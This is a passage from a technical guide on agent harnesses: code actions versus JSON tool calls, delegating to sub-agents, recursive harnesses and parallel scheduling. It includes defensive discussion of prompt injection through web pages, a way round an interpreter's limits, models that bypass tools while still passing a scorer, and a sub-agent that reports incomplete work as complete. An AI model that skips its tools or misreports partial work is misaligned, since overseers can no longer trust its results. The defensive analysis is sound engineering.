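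Four of the benchmark's categories have several independent calls per request. In two of them, Patel and colleagues found that code scored 14.1 points lower on average than JSON, 71.4 percent against 85.5. In the other two, which use requests from real users, code scored 56.8 percent against 66.1. The line-break errors could account for both gaps, because if three of the 14 models failed completely, an average of 85.5 would fall by about 18 points and an average of 66.1 by about 14. The 14.1-point gap narrows when those models are excluded. The entries in these categories need only a few calls each, so they provide little evidence about the limits of each format when a model starts dozens of calls at once.

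The chaining test had 52 entries with 2 to 20 dependent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8 percent with JSON and 96.2 percent with code, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.8 and 94.2 percent. Patel and colleagues report that the advantage of code grows with chain length and reaches 18.8 points at 12 calls or more, though only a few entries are that long. Over all lengths, code did better than JSON for six models, equally well for one and worse for seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points lower with code. Most models finished a chain in roughly half the time with code, because they didn't have to run again after every call. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code, because it reasoned at length before writing the script.

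Patel and colleagues also tested the effect of adding many irrelevant tool definitions to the context. As the number of definitions increased to 128, the average of the per-model scores rose from 72.6 to 78.1 percent with code and fell from 83.6 to 81.3 percent with JSON. They present this as evidence that code is robust, but JSON scored higher both before and after the definitions were added.

With fewer than about 26 simultaneous calls, code used more tokens than JSON because of the added instructions for writing scripts. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. The tools in this benchmark return almost nothing, so the comparison doesn't include the tokens a script can save by keeping large results out of the model's context.

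### A chain that ignores its own results

In one entry in the chaining test, the task is to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. A script would naturally pass the first tool's result to the second. But the benchmark's tools are stubs that return their arguments without calculating anything, so the circumference tool returns only the radius, 7.

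In the paper's sample run, the script calls the circumference tool but does not use the result. It calculates 2 × π × 7 itself and passes 43.98 to the perimeter tool. The scorer marks both calls as correct. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the model supplies such intermediate values from its own knowledge, and that their results may not apply to tools whose results affect later calls.

The chaining scores therefore measure whether a model can write the right calls when it already knows, or can calculate, the intermediate values. This is a reasonable test of how well it writes arguments, but it doesn't test whether an agent uses what its tools return, which is the usual reason for giving it tools.

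The difference matters for the route files because a model can produce the formula for a circumference from its training, but it needs to be given the name of the login function in somebody's application. Suppose a script calls a tool to look up a folder's login function, then searches the folder for that function's name. The folder uses `checkSession`, but the model hard-coded `requireLogin` in the search because most applications in its training data use a similar name. The script still calls both tools in the right order with valid arguments, so an auditor who looked only at a list of calls would find nothing wrong.

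The script would reveal the mistake, because an argument that comes from a tool appears in the code as a variable holding the tool's result, while an invented one appears as fixed text or a separate calculation. With JSON calls, the second call contains only a finished value, and the auditor has to compare it with the earlier result to guess where it came from. Code can therefore be easier to audit than JSON, if the trace keeps the script and every result it used. CaMeL, a defence against malicious tool outputs, uses the same property.

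Neither format forces a model to use its tools. In another of Patel and colleagues' tests, when asked questions such as which three countries have the most people, models often answered without looking up each country's population. The answers were right, so checking only the final answer would not have shown that the models had skipped the lookups.

### Which calls belong in one block

*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested code actions on tools that return real data, including map services and financial databases. Its agent has a single tool, also called HyperTool, which takes a block of Python as input. The code calls the ordinary tools through a function named `call_tool`, and whatever it stores in the variable `result` goes back to the model.

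In one task, the agent must find the café with the smallest difference between the driving time from one apartment building and the walking time from another. With separate calls, the model receives the coordinates of the buildings, lists of cafés and tables of travel times, and compares the times itself. With HyperTool, one block of code requests both sets of travel times, calculates the differences and returns a sorted list, in which the best café has a difference of 158 seconds.

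Du and colleagues sort the blocks into five classes. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the route files.

| Class | What the block does | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Atomic | Makes one tool call | Read file 17 |
| Chaining | Passes one tool's output to the next tool | Find the file that defines `requireLogin`, then read it |
| Transform | Filters or reshapes what a tool returns | Read a file and keep only the route lines |
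| Aggregate | Makes several calls and combines the results | Count the unprotected routes in all 40 files |
| Helper | Defines its own function for repeated work | Define a function that reads long files in sections, and use it on every file |

In tests by Du and colleagues, 55.7 percent of the code blocks went beyond a single call, most often by chaining calls (35.4 percent of all blocks). Aggregate blocks were the longest, averaging 45 lines overall and 75 in tasks that managed code repositories. An auditor has to read every line of such a block, because one wrong sorting condition can change the answer and the model receives only the final list. Du and colleagues name this loss of visibility as a risk of their design.

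Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, were trained on HyperTool runs generated by a larger model. For comparison, the same models were also trained to make separate calls on the same tasks. On the benchmark MCP-Universe, the 8B model solved 33.3 percent of tasks with code blocks and 20.9 percent with separate calls, and the 32B model solved 35.3 and 24.2 percent. Models using blocks could also use more tools per run. Each run was limited to 50 tool calls, but a whole block apparently counted as one call, because the 8B model used an average of 48 underlying tools in 21 calls.

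The mix of errors also changed. Wrong choices of tool disappeared, and failures while running a call became much rarer. Premature final answers rose from 29.8 to 54.9 percent of all failures, partly because the other kinds of failure shrank. Du and colleagues suggest that short, finished-looking results can also make a model overconfident, so that it skips further checks. An example of such a result is a script printing "no unprotected routes" for a shortened file.

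Under their rule, a block should end when a result must go back to the model because it might change the plan, its format is unknown or it needs interpretation. Predictable steps can stay in the block. The 8B model had trouble choosing between formats. It solved only 26.9 percent of the tasks when it could make separate calls as well as write blocks.

### A manager that writes code and a sub-agent that doesn't

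smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, allows a different mix, in which each agent uses one format throughout. Hugging Face's *Orchestrate a multi-agent system* builds a manager that writes Python and a sub-agent that searches the web with JSON calls. The manager can call the sub-agent from its code like any other tool, with a query as the argument. Hugging Face's reason is that web browsing proceeds one step at a time and needs no parallel calls, so JSON works well for it. The manager plans and calculates, which suits code.

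The tutorial's sample question is how much electric power the largest AI training runs will need in 2030 if their growth continues. The system answers 303.74 gigawatts, which is 5 × 1.798⁷. The 5 gigawatts come from an estimate by the head of Amazon's cloud business, and the annual growth of 79.8 percent comes from market research. The code did the multiplication correctly, but whichever agent reads the source must judge whether that growth rate applies to electric power, and an error in that judgment carries into the answer.

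Pairing a coding agent with a JSON tool-calling sub-agent makes sense when the sub-agent needs only a few calls and has to read each result before choosing the next. Hugging Face's *Writing actions as code snippets or JSON blobs* similarly recommends JSON agents for simple systems without variables or complex calls. JSON calls are also safer if the sub-agent reads untrusted text. If it follows a malicious instruction on a web page, it can use only the tools on its list, while an agent that runs arbitrary code has many more ways to do harm.

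The route files fit this design well. The orchestrator writes a script that gives each file to a sub-agent, the sub-agent reads the file with JSON calls and judges its login checks, and the script collects the verdicts. The sub-agents must answer in a fixed format so that the script can sort their answers reliably. The design loses its advantage if a sub-agent has to make the same call dozens of times or search a large table, because it then needs code as much as the orchestrator does.

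### What it takes to run a model's code safely

A harness that accepts only JSON can reject a call to any tool that isn't on its list. Code written by the model can do whatever its environment permits, so the builder has to restrict the environment as well. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* lists several ways a model might come to write harmful code: it might make a mistake, someone may have tampered with it, a web page might contain instructions for it, or someone might misuse a public agent.

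By default, smolagents runs code on the user's computer, in an interpreter that blocks unapproved libraries and stops endless loops. Hugging Face shows how a program could get around these limits by using an ordinary, approved image library to fill the disk with pictures. Hugging Face's later reference page, *Python code executors*, warns that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends running untrusted code remotely.

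Sub-agents are harder to use when the manager's script runs in a remote sandbox. A sub-agent called from inside the sandbox has to call a model, which requires an access key. In the 2025 guide, Hugging Face kept such keys out of the sandbox, so the call failed. The workaround was to run all the agents inside the sandbox and pass in the key, which exposes it to the code that the sandbox is meant to isolate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services avoid this problem by pausing the script while the developer's application runs the tools outside the sandbox with its own keys.

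Pausing also lets the user approve calls one by one. With JSON calls, the harness can show the user each request before running it. If a script's tools are ordinary functions in the same program, the script doesn't pause between calls unless the builder adds a check. Approving the script in advance is a poor substitute, because a user who sees `delete_file(path)` inside a loop doesn't know which files it will delete. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when it comes from a program, and to use direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval.

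Approvals also have to arrive in time, because a script in Anthropic's service waits only about four minutes for a tool result. If approval takes longer, the script receives an error, and Claude typically tries the call again. If the application still runs the first request after the late approval, it may carry out the same action twice. Tools that change something should therefore be safe to repeat, or the developer should keep them out of scripts.

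For the route files, the owner can let scripts call `list_files` and `read_file`, and require a direct call for any tool that edits code. If the review finds ten missing login checks, the owner sees ten separate edits, each with its path and new text, before the harness applies them.

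## Writing a delegation to a sub-agent

An orchestrator that gives the 40 route files to sub-agents has to tell each one what to do. A Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, so Anthropic advises putting any file paths, error messages and decisions it needs into the prompt. A complete delegation has six parts, though not all of them belong in the prompt.

| Part | For one route file | What can happen without it |
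| :- | :- | :- |
| Goal | List every route that lacks a login check | The sub-agent reviews the file's security in general and mentions login checks in passing |
| Context | The login function is called `requireLogin` | It accepts another function with a similar name |
| Tools and permissions | Reading and searching only | It "fixes" the file it was supposed to judge |
| Form of the result | Line numbers of the unprotected routes, and the last line read | The orchestrator gets 40 answers in 40 formats |
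| Stopping rule | Stop after the last line of the file | It stops early, or wanders through the rest of the codebase |
| Limits on depth and cost | No further sub-agents, at most ten turns | One file turns into a tree of agents |

The sub-agent receives the goal, the context and the stopping rule only as text, which it can misread or ignore. The harness can enforce the permissions, the numerical limits and which tools the sub-agent can use, and can check the format of the result.

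### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Even a project-wide rule may not reach a sub-agent. Claude Code's built-in agents for exploring code and planning skip the project's instruction file to save time and tokens, so Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends restating any rule the sub-agent must follow, such as an instruction to ignore a certain folder. A fork avoids the problem because it copies the whole conversation. It also reuses the orchestrator's cached text, which makes it cheaper than a fresh sub-agent when the task needs that context anyway. But a fork asked to check a route file would also inherit any earlier guess by the orchestrator that the file is safe.

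The case for restricting tools comes partly from OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs in the terminal. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) says that early versions gave sub-agents the same tools as the main agent. This cluttered their context and confused their roles, and agents conflicted when they updated the same to-do list at once. Now only the main agent can change that list, and each sub-agent gets only the tools for its role. A sub-agent that explores code can't edit a file by accident, because its model never receives the definition of an editing tool. Bui reports better focus and efficiency but gives no figures.

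A tool list can also be too short. If the builder leaves out a tool, a Claude Code sub-agent gets no error message and works without it. A route checker with no search tool can't look up what `requireLogin` does, so it may judge the function by its name.

OpenDev's early sub-agents also had no clear stopping rule, and the one that explored code kept reading the same files. Bui fixed this with instructions to stop when the evidence is clear, when progress stalls or when the agent rereads a file. The first instruction would be risky in an audit, because the sub-agent with file 17 thought the evidence was clear after the first part of the file. A rule that names the file's last line as the stopping point is safer because it doesn't depend on the sub-agent's confidence. A turn limit can be a backstop, and Claude Code marks the output as partial when a sub-agent reaches it.

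By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main agent and 20 running at once. It doesn't limit their total number, and it limits spending only if the builder sets a cap. If every agent started ten others, three layers would hold 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents. Anthropic warns that its model Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. An instruction not to delegate influences the model but doesn't prevent it from delegating, so Anthropic recommends setting hard limits as well. The route files need only one layer of sub-agents.

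### A JSON call or a function in a script

An orchestrator can start a sub-agent with a JSON tool call, just as it would read a file. In the simplified notation used earlier, a delegation looks like this:

```json
{"tool": "Agent", "subagent_type": "route-checker",
 "prompt": "Read routes/orders.ts to its last line. List every route that does not call requireLogin, with its line number. Report the number of the last line you read. Then stop."}
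```

The name `route-checker` refers to a definition the owner wrote beforehand, which includes the tool list and turn limit. The orchestrator writes only the prompt for each delegation, and it can adapt that prompt to the information it has gathered so far.

The orchestrator also has to write every prompt out in full. At 200 tokens each, 40 prompts come to 8,000 tokens, and the orchestrator may leave out a file or change the wording. If it sends all 40 calls at once, Claude Code rejects those beyond the limit of 20 running sub-agents and returns an error containing an instruction not to retry. The orchestrator then has to keep track of the rejected calls and start them later.

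A function inside a script avoids the repetition. The model writes the prompt once, with a variable for the path, and a loop fills in the 40 paths. To compare every pair of route files for inconsistent login checks, an orchestrator would need 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 sub-agents. It could start them all with two nested loops, which take a few lines, instead of writing 780 JSON calls. But every sub-agent gets the same instructions, so a mistake in the template affects all of them.

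### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed an earlier form of this use of scripts to handle inputs far longer than a context window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The results stay in variables, and the model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints. The run ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`.

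The agent makes these calls through ordinary functions. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) includes a prompt for such a system that lists `llm_query` for a single model call, `llm_query_batched` for many calls at once, and `rlm_query` for a call that starts another recursive language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested several recursion depths. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call plain models, and at greater depths it can also start other recursive models. The table gives the scores with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the model it calls.

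| Maximum depth | Questions about a codebase | Research over 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding matching pairs of entries |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Calling other models helped most on the two tasks in the right-hand columns, where the answer depends on nearly every entry. On research questions, which need only a few of the documents, the Python session alone scored 88 percent. Depth beyond 1 clearly helped only on the pairs test, which has just 20 questions. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the codebase score fell from 66 at depth 0 to 56 at depth 1.

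*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, is more negative about depth. It describes redundant calls, broken output formats, long delays and steep growth in token use. These problems and the mixed results in the table support a low default depth limit.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

A plain model call can label text, but it can't open a file or run a search. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) therefore replaces the model call with a complete agent. A parent agent inspects the task and decides how to divide it. For one to five entries, it starts sub-agents with JSON calls. For more than five, it writes a Python script that runs the sub-agents in parallel, starting each one with a `Task()` call.

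Each sub-agent has tools for files, shell commands and web search, and works in its own workspace without access to the parent's context or to other sub-agents. It writes its result to a file as a JSON record. The script combines the records, and the parent receives only what the script prints. Sub-agents can write scripts and start sub-agents of their own, down to a default depth of 3.

Lumer and colleagues tested the design on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark whose documents can contain thousands of short entries. To answer a typical question, a system must classify the entries, for example as spam or not, and then count or compare them. The documents range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. All four systems in the table use GPT-5.

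| System | Score |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-5 with the whole document in its input | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | 64.38% |
| Codex coding agent | 71.75% |
| Recursive agent harness | 81.36% |

The recursive agent harness scored 89.77 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gain over Codex to their sub-agents reading the entries and judging what they mean, whereas a single coding agent tends to write one script that searches for text patterns.

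The 95 percent interval for the 9.6-point gain over Codex runs from 4.2 to 14.8 points. It treats the Codex score as exact, because Lumer and colleagues took the three lower scores from an earlier study and didn't have the individual answers. Both systems use the same model, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gain. But the harnesses differ in many ways, and no test varies only the recursion depth, the number of entries per sub-agent or the way sub-agents are started, so the result is stronger evidence for the system as a whole than for recursion.

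The scores by document length weaken the case further. With GPT-5, the harness averaged about 93 percent on documents of up to 64,000 tokens and about 66 percent on longer ones. At 4 million tokens it scored 66.7 percent, which is below Codex's overall average, although the paper's text puts it above. A fair comparison would require Codex's scores by length. Still, the harness did best on documents short enough for a single agent to read whole, while sub-agents would presumably matter most on longer ones.

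Lumer and colleagues name three sources of lost points:

- On a few questions, mostly about long documents, the parent answered directly without starting any sub-agents. This contradicts another passage in the paper, according to which every run produced a script with `Task()` calls.
- Counting questions scored only 69.33 percent. The benchmark gives a count that is off by one 0.75 points and a count that is off by two 0.5625. Lumer and colleagues attribute the loss to this rule and to small counting errors. A missing result from one sub-agent could have the same effect, but they don't examine that possibility.
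- There were only five questions about dates, so the 60 percent score on them means little.

They also didn't measure token use or running time with GPT-5. They expect both to come mostly from sub-agents rereading the same document, and suggest caching to reduce them.

In *Spine*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design by adapting Codex to delegate every subtask to a sub-agent, which could delegate again. On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of long series of changes to existing software, this raised the score from 38.1 to 42.4 percent and the total cost from $681 to $1,750. That is 2.6 times the cost, at the low end of what Lyu and colleagues found for programming tasks. In one milestone, the parent agent tried to start sub-agents 14 times, hitting a limit on three of those attempts, and called a waiting function 12 times.

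Xiang and colleagues' own system, Spine, scored 42.6 percent for $461. Its agent marks where a subtask begins and ends but does the work itself. When the subtask is finished, the harness keeps the full record in storage and leaves only the result in the agent's context. An agent can therefore drop old details without paying for a second agent, so delegation is worth its cost mainly for tasks that can run at the same time, such as the work on the 40 route files.

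### How a dynamic workflow runs

Dynamic workflows bring the same idea into Claude Code. Claude writes a JavaScript program with three main functions. `agent()` starts one sub-agent, `pipeline()` takes a list and starts one per item, and `parallel()` launches several agent tasks together and continues only when every one has ended. Anthropic's documentation describes a run roughly as follows:

1. The user asks for a workflow, and Claude writes the script. By default Claude aims for fewer than ten sub-agents, so an owner who wants one per file should ask for that.
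2. Claude Code shows the planned phases and offers to display the script. In manual mode it asks for approval before every run. In auto mode it asks only before the first, and in non-interactive sessions it never shows this prompt.
3. The script runs in the background, separately from the conversation. It can't open files or run commands, so its sub-agents do that. By default at most 16 of them run at once, and a whole run can start no more than 1,000. The next section explains how to schedule them.
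4. If the script specifies a format for an answer, called a schema, Claude Code checks the answer against it. After five failed attempts, the call ends with an error.
5. If the user stops a sub-agent, or an API error ends it for good, `agent()` returns `null`, JavaScript's marker for an empty value. A sub-agent that stops producing output restarts up to five times. If the last attempt also stalls, `pipeline()` and `parallel()` put `null` in its place and carry on.
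6. When the script ends, Claude receives its final output.

A user can't answer questions during a run, except to grant permissions, so Anthropic recommends a separate workflow for each stage that needs human approval. Anthropic lets the user cap a workflow's tokens by stating a budget in the request.

If a run stops, the user can resume it in the same session. Sub-agents that finished return their saved results, but a failed one runs again along with every sub-agent that started after it. If the sub-agents start in file order and the one for file 9 fails, a relaunch repeats 32 of the 40 checks. Running the workflow again on file 9 alone would repeat fewer checks.

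Resuming doesn't help with file 17. That sub-agent finished normally, so a relaunch returns the same wrong answer from storage.

### A script for the 40 files

The script below checks each route file and reports what happened to it. The owner lists each file's path and its line count on disk in `args`, the workflow's input.

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'check-routes',
  description: 'Find routes without a login check',
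}

const shape = {
  type: 'object',
  required: ['lastLine', 'missing', 'notes'],
  properties: {
    lastLine: { type: 'integer' },
    missing: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } },
    notes: { type: 'string' },
  },
}

const answers = await pipeline(args.files, file =>
  agent(
    `Read ${file.path} to its last line. List every route that does not
     call requireLogin, with its line number. Report the number of the
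     last line you read. Put anything else that affects login checks in
     notes. Do not edit files or start other agents. Then stop.`,
    { label: file.path, schema: shape },
  ),
)

return args.files.map((file, i) => {
  const answer = answers[i]
  if (!answer) return { file: file.path, status: 'not checked' }
  const status = answer.lastLine === file.lines ? 'read in full' : 'partly read'
  return { file: file.path, status, ...answer }
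})
```

The ban on editing in this prompt is only an instruction. Workflow sub-agents follow the session's permission rules, so the owner should also block the editing tools in those rules before starting the run.

Anthropic's sample script for the same job is shorter. It has one sub-agent list the files, starts another for each file on that list, and ends with `return audits.filter(Boolean)`, which removes every `null` from the results. If API errors end the sub-agents for files 9 and 31, the script returns 38 answers and no sign that two are missing. The answers are free text, so they may not name their files. If Claude then sums them up as "three routes lack a login check", files 9 and 31 appear to have passed.

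The filter is useful because code written to handle an answer may crash on a `null`, but an audit should count a failed check as a result. Anthropic follows this principle elsewhere. Claude Code rejects a list of more than 4,096 items with an error, because a silent cap would drop part of the work. When the checking agents in its research workflow fail, the report lists the claim as unverified instead of refuted.

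The longer script avoids the problem by starting from the owner's list of files instead of the answers that came back. It always returns 40 entries, and files 9 and 31 appear as "not checked". It also doesn't rely on a sub-agent to find the files, whereas Anthropic's version leaves out any file that the first sub-agent overlooks.

The line count is there to catch cuts like the one in file 17. If the sub-agent reports line 100 of a 200-line file, the script marks the file as "partly read". The sub-agent never sees the true count, so it can't copy it. The schema alone would not have caught the error, because an empty list of unprotected routes is valid even when it is wrong. The check still depends on the sub-agent reporting the line number correctly, which is easier if the tool numbers the lines. It doesn't test whether the sub-agent judged the lines well.

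### What a returned result leaves out

A sub-agent's result usually omits details that would help someone check it, such as which lines the sub-agent read, which searches failed and what it was unsure about. Anthropic suggests explicitly telling the orchestrator to pass on a sub-agent's exact words when they matter, so that the final answer doesn't lose more detail.

How much survives depends partly on the form of the result:

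| Form | Example for file 17 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Prose | "All routes in this file check for a login." | Has room for doubts and unexpected findings | A script can't reliably sort it or notice what is missing |
| Structured data | `{"lastLine": 100, "missing": [], "notes": ""}` | A script can check and count it | Drops whatever has no field |
| File reference | `findings/17.json`, with every route and its login check | Keeps the detail out of the orchestrator's context | Helps only if someone opens the file |

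Structured data suits the route files best because the script has to compare 40 answers. It works less well when a sub-agent discovers something that the format's designer didn't expect. If the format had fields only for line numbers, the sub-agent for file 5 would have nowhere to report the shared login check from the earlier example. The script therefore includes a `notes` field, which somebody still has to read.

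When a tool's output exceeds 8,000 characters, Bui's harness, OpenDev, saves it to a file and gives the agent the path and a preview of the first 500 characters. The same method works for a sub-agent's findings, but the preview should contain the verdict and the number of lines read, since many readers won't open the file. The file also has to remain available after the sub-agent's workspace is deleted, or the path won't work.

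The orchestrator can sometimes recover a lost detail by asking for it. Claude Code can resume a finished sub-agent with its full conversation, including every tool result, and ask it a follow-up question, though the built-in exploring and planning agents can't be resumed. Asking which line the sub-agent read last would reveal the gap in file 17, whereas asking "are you sure?" probably would not, because the resumed sub-agent still has only the shortened text. The saved transcripts, covered under recording, let a person make the same check without relying on the sub-agent's answer.

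## Running tool calls and sub-agents in parallel

The route-checking script can run its sub-agents in parallel because no check depends on another's result. Most larger jobs also contain steps that depend on earlier ones, and an orchestrator that starts such a step too early gets an error or a wrong result.

### Dependencies and the minimum time

A dependency graph shows which calls can run in parallel. It has an arrow from each call to every call that needs its result. Two calls can run at the same time if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. The whole job takes at least as long as the slowest path, however many calls run at once.

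For the route files, the graph might have these steps:

| Step | Has to wait for | Time |
| :- | :- | :- |
| List the route files | Nothing | 5 s |
| Find the login function | Nothing | 20 s |
| Check one route file (40 times) | Both steps above | 30 s, or 120 s for one long file |
| Merge the answers | All 40 checks | 15 s |

The longest path, from finding the login function through the slow check to the merge, takes 20 + 120 + 15 = 155 seconds. Splitting the long file between two sub-agents could shorten this path, but just adding more sub-agents can't.

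A call can also depend on a change that another call makes. For example, a test run has to wait for the edit it tests, even though it uses no value that the edit returns. *ParaAgent* (2026) calls both kinds hard dependencies and distinguishes them from soft ones, where an order is usual but not required. Language models judged pairs of tools from a library of 50,011 tools and accepted 43,087 hard dependencies and 104,416 soft ones. An agent that treats every soft dependency as hard would therefore often wait unnecessarily.

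Models make mistakes when they draw these graphs. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 jobs that needed several tools, and compared each model's graph with one established by running the tools in different orders. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.839 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented arrows, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.663. It makes sense to keep a doubtful arrow, because an invented arrow only wastes time, while a missing one can let a call start before its input exists.

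### LLMCompiler

An early system applied such graphs to function calls, another name for tool calls. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, took the idea from compilers, programs that translate source code and look for instructions a processor can run simultaneously. Suppose a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. LLMCompiler handles the question as follows:

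1. A language model, the planner, writes the whole plan: a search for Microsoft's value, labelled `$1`, a search for Apple's, labelled `$2`, and a calculation that uses `$1` and `$2`.
2. Ordinary software starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, so both searches begin at once.
3. When the results arrive, the software replaces `$1` and `$2` with the actual figures and starts the calculation.
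4. A model writes the answer from the results, or the planner uses them to make a new plan.

The table compares average times on GPT models with those of ReAct, an agent loop that makes one call at a time, and OpenAI's own parallel function calling, introduced in 2023.

| Questions | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Two independent searches | 7.1 s | 4.4 s | 4.0 s |
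| Eight independent searches | 20.5 s | 7.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Searches followed by calculations | 35.9 s | 19.3 s | 16.7 s |

Running eight searches in parallel made LLMCompiler 3.7 times as fast, not eight times, presumably because planning and writing the answer still take time. LLMCompiler planned every layer of the graph of dependencies between calls in one pass, while OpenAI's parallel function calling could request only the calls that were ready immediately, so it needed another model pass for each layer.

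The planner can't do this when the next step depends on an unpredictable result. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, it could plan only one round of guesses at a time, though the system was still 2.9 times as fast as a sequential search. Code actions now serve much of the same purpose, with ordinary variables in place of `$1` and `$2`.

### Parallel tool calls and parallel sub-agents

In parallel tool calling, a single model reply contains several tool calls. The harness runs them together and returns all the results to the same context window, and the model continues once the slowest call has finished. *W&D* (2026) points out that the model then reasons once for the whole group instead of once per call.

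Each parallel sub-agent runs its own loop, so one can make a dozen calls, each depending on the last, while the others do the same with different files. In Bui's OpenDev, the harness runs sub-agents at the same time when the orchestrator requests them in the same reply. Anthropic warns that unless the builder makes sub-agents parallel, they run one after another, and the user pays for several agents without saving time.

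Starting more sub-agents doesn't help if one of them has much more work than the others. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) therefore measures a parallel group by the number of steps in its longest branch. If one sub-agent makes 30 tool calls and nine others make five each, the group counts as 30 steps, and adding ten more sub-agents with five calls each would not change that. The measure ignores how long each call takes.

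In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and also found that running more sub-agents at once did not always save more time. Kimi-k2.5 kept the most running at once, but Gemini-3-flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the orchestrator avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

### Scheduling 40 checks

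Suppose ten sub-agents can run at once. As in the graph above, 39 of the checks take 30 seconds each and one takes 120.

| Schedule | Time for all 40 checks |
| :- | :- |
| One at a time | 1,290 s |
| Ten at a time, slow check first | 150 s |
| Ten at a time, slow check last | 210 s |
| Fixed batches of ten, slow check anywhere | 210 s |

Consider 40 checks, of which 39 take 30 seconds each and one takes 120 seconds. Run one at a time, they take 1,290 seconds. With ten slots running in parallel, they take 150 seconds if the slow check starts first, because the other nine slots complete 36 checks while it runs and the last three take another 30 seconds. If the slow check starts last, it begins after 90 seconds and ends at 210, and nine of the ten slots are idle for the final 90 seconds.

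The owner can avoid this by checking the files in order of line count, longest first. In that order, and with 11 places instead of ten, the checks would take 120 seconds, which is the minimum for this list regardless of how many places are added.

Fixed batches are slow because the script waits for all ten checks to finish before it starts the next ten. Even with the slow check first, the four batches take 120 + 3 × 30 = 210 seconds. Starting another check as soon as one finishes avoids the wait.

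The same choice arises between stages. If a second sub-agent confirms each missing login check, it can start as soon as the first one reports, and the owner may see a confirmed problem after a minute. A script in a Claude Code workflow can do this by using `pipeline()` instead of `parallel()` and starting the second sub-agent inside the function that handles each file. Waiting for all the results is still right when the next step needs them all, as the merge does.

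When a workflow starts several similar sub-agents, Anthropic's Claude Code also delays all but the first for up to five seconds by default, so that the rest can reuse the first one's cached instructions.

Running too many calls at once can overload a machine. In simulations based on measured tool runs, Chen and colleagues found that starting every call as soon as its inputs were ready took 8.6 seconds on average and caused the most overload. Running the calls one at a time took 15.2 seconds. A simple scheduler, given the memory and processing power each call needed, took 9.1 seconds and caused no more overload than running them one at a time. Reading route files needs few resources, but 40 sub-agents that each start a test suite could overwhelm a laptop.

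### How many calls a model can write at once

Before any calls can run in parallel, the model has to write them all. Patel and colleagues tested this with 32 requests that each needed 7 to 48 independent calls. Thirteen of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON, but ten of those scored 100 percent with both. GPT-5 showed the clearest gain, from 71.9 percent with JSON to 96.9 percent with code. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.9 to 90.6 percent, again because of its line-break errors. With only 32 requests, the 95 percent interval for even a perfect score extends down to about 89 percent.

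Patel and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that needed more tool calls. With JSON, it scored 100 percent at up to 70 calls, 75 percent at 72 and zero at 100. With code, it scored 100 percent at 72 and 100 calls. They describe the JSON failures as calls being dropped entirely, although a request counts as failed even if only one call is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100 percent with JSON at 100 calls, so the JSON format doesn't cause the limit.

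Forty calls are within the range most of these models handled in either format. The tools were stubs, so the test doesn't show whether a real service could answer forty calls at once.

Writing the calls in code doesn't make them parallel either. The earlier script for reading the route files waits for each file before requesting the next. This line requests them all together:

```python
texts = await asyncio.gather(*(read_file(path) for path in paths))
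```

### Agents that edit the same code

Two sub-agents can safely read the same file at once, but if both edit it, one may overwrite the other's work. The usual remedy is to give each its own working copy, called a worktree in Git, the most common version-control program. Each sub-agent saves its changes there as a commit, and the orchestrator merges the commits into the main version.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared this with a shared copy in which a manager told the agents to stay out of each other's files. The table gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks, one for reproducing research papers and one for writing Python libraries.

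| Benchmark | Single agent | Several agents, shared copy | Several agents, separate copies |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The system with separate copies did better than a single agent but took 1,583 seconds instead of 693 on Commit0-Lite. The agents wrote code in parallel, but the manager merged it one piece at a time, with tests. Eight agents scored lower than four, partly because they had more conflicts to resolve.

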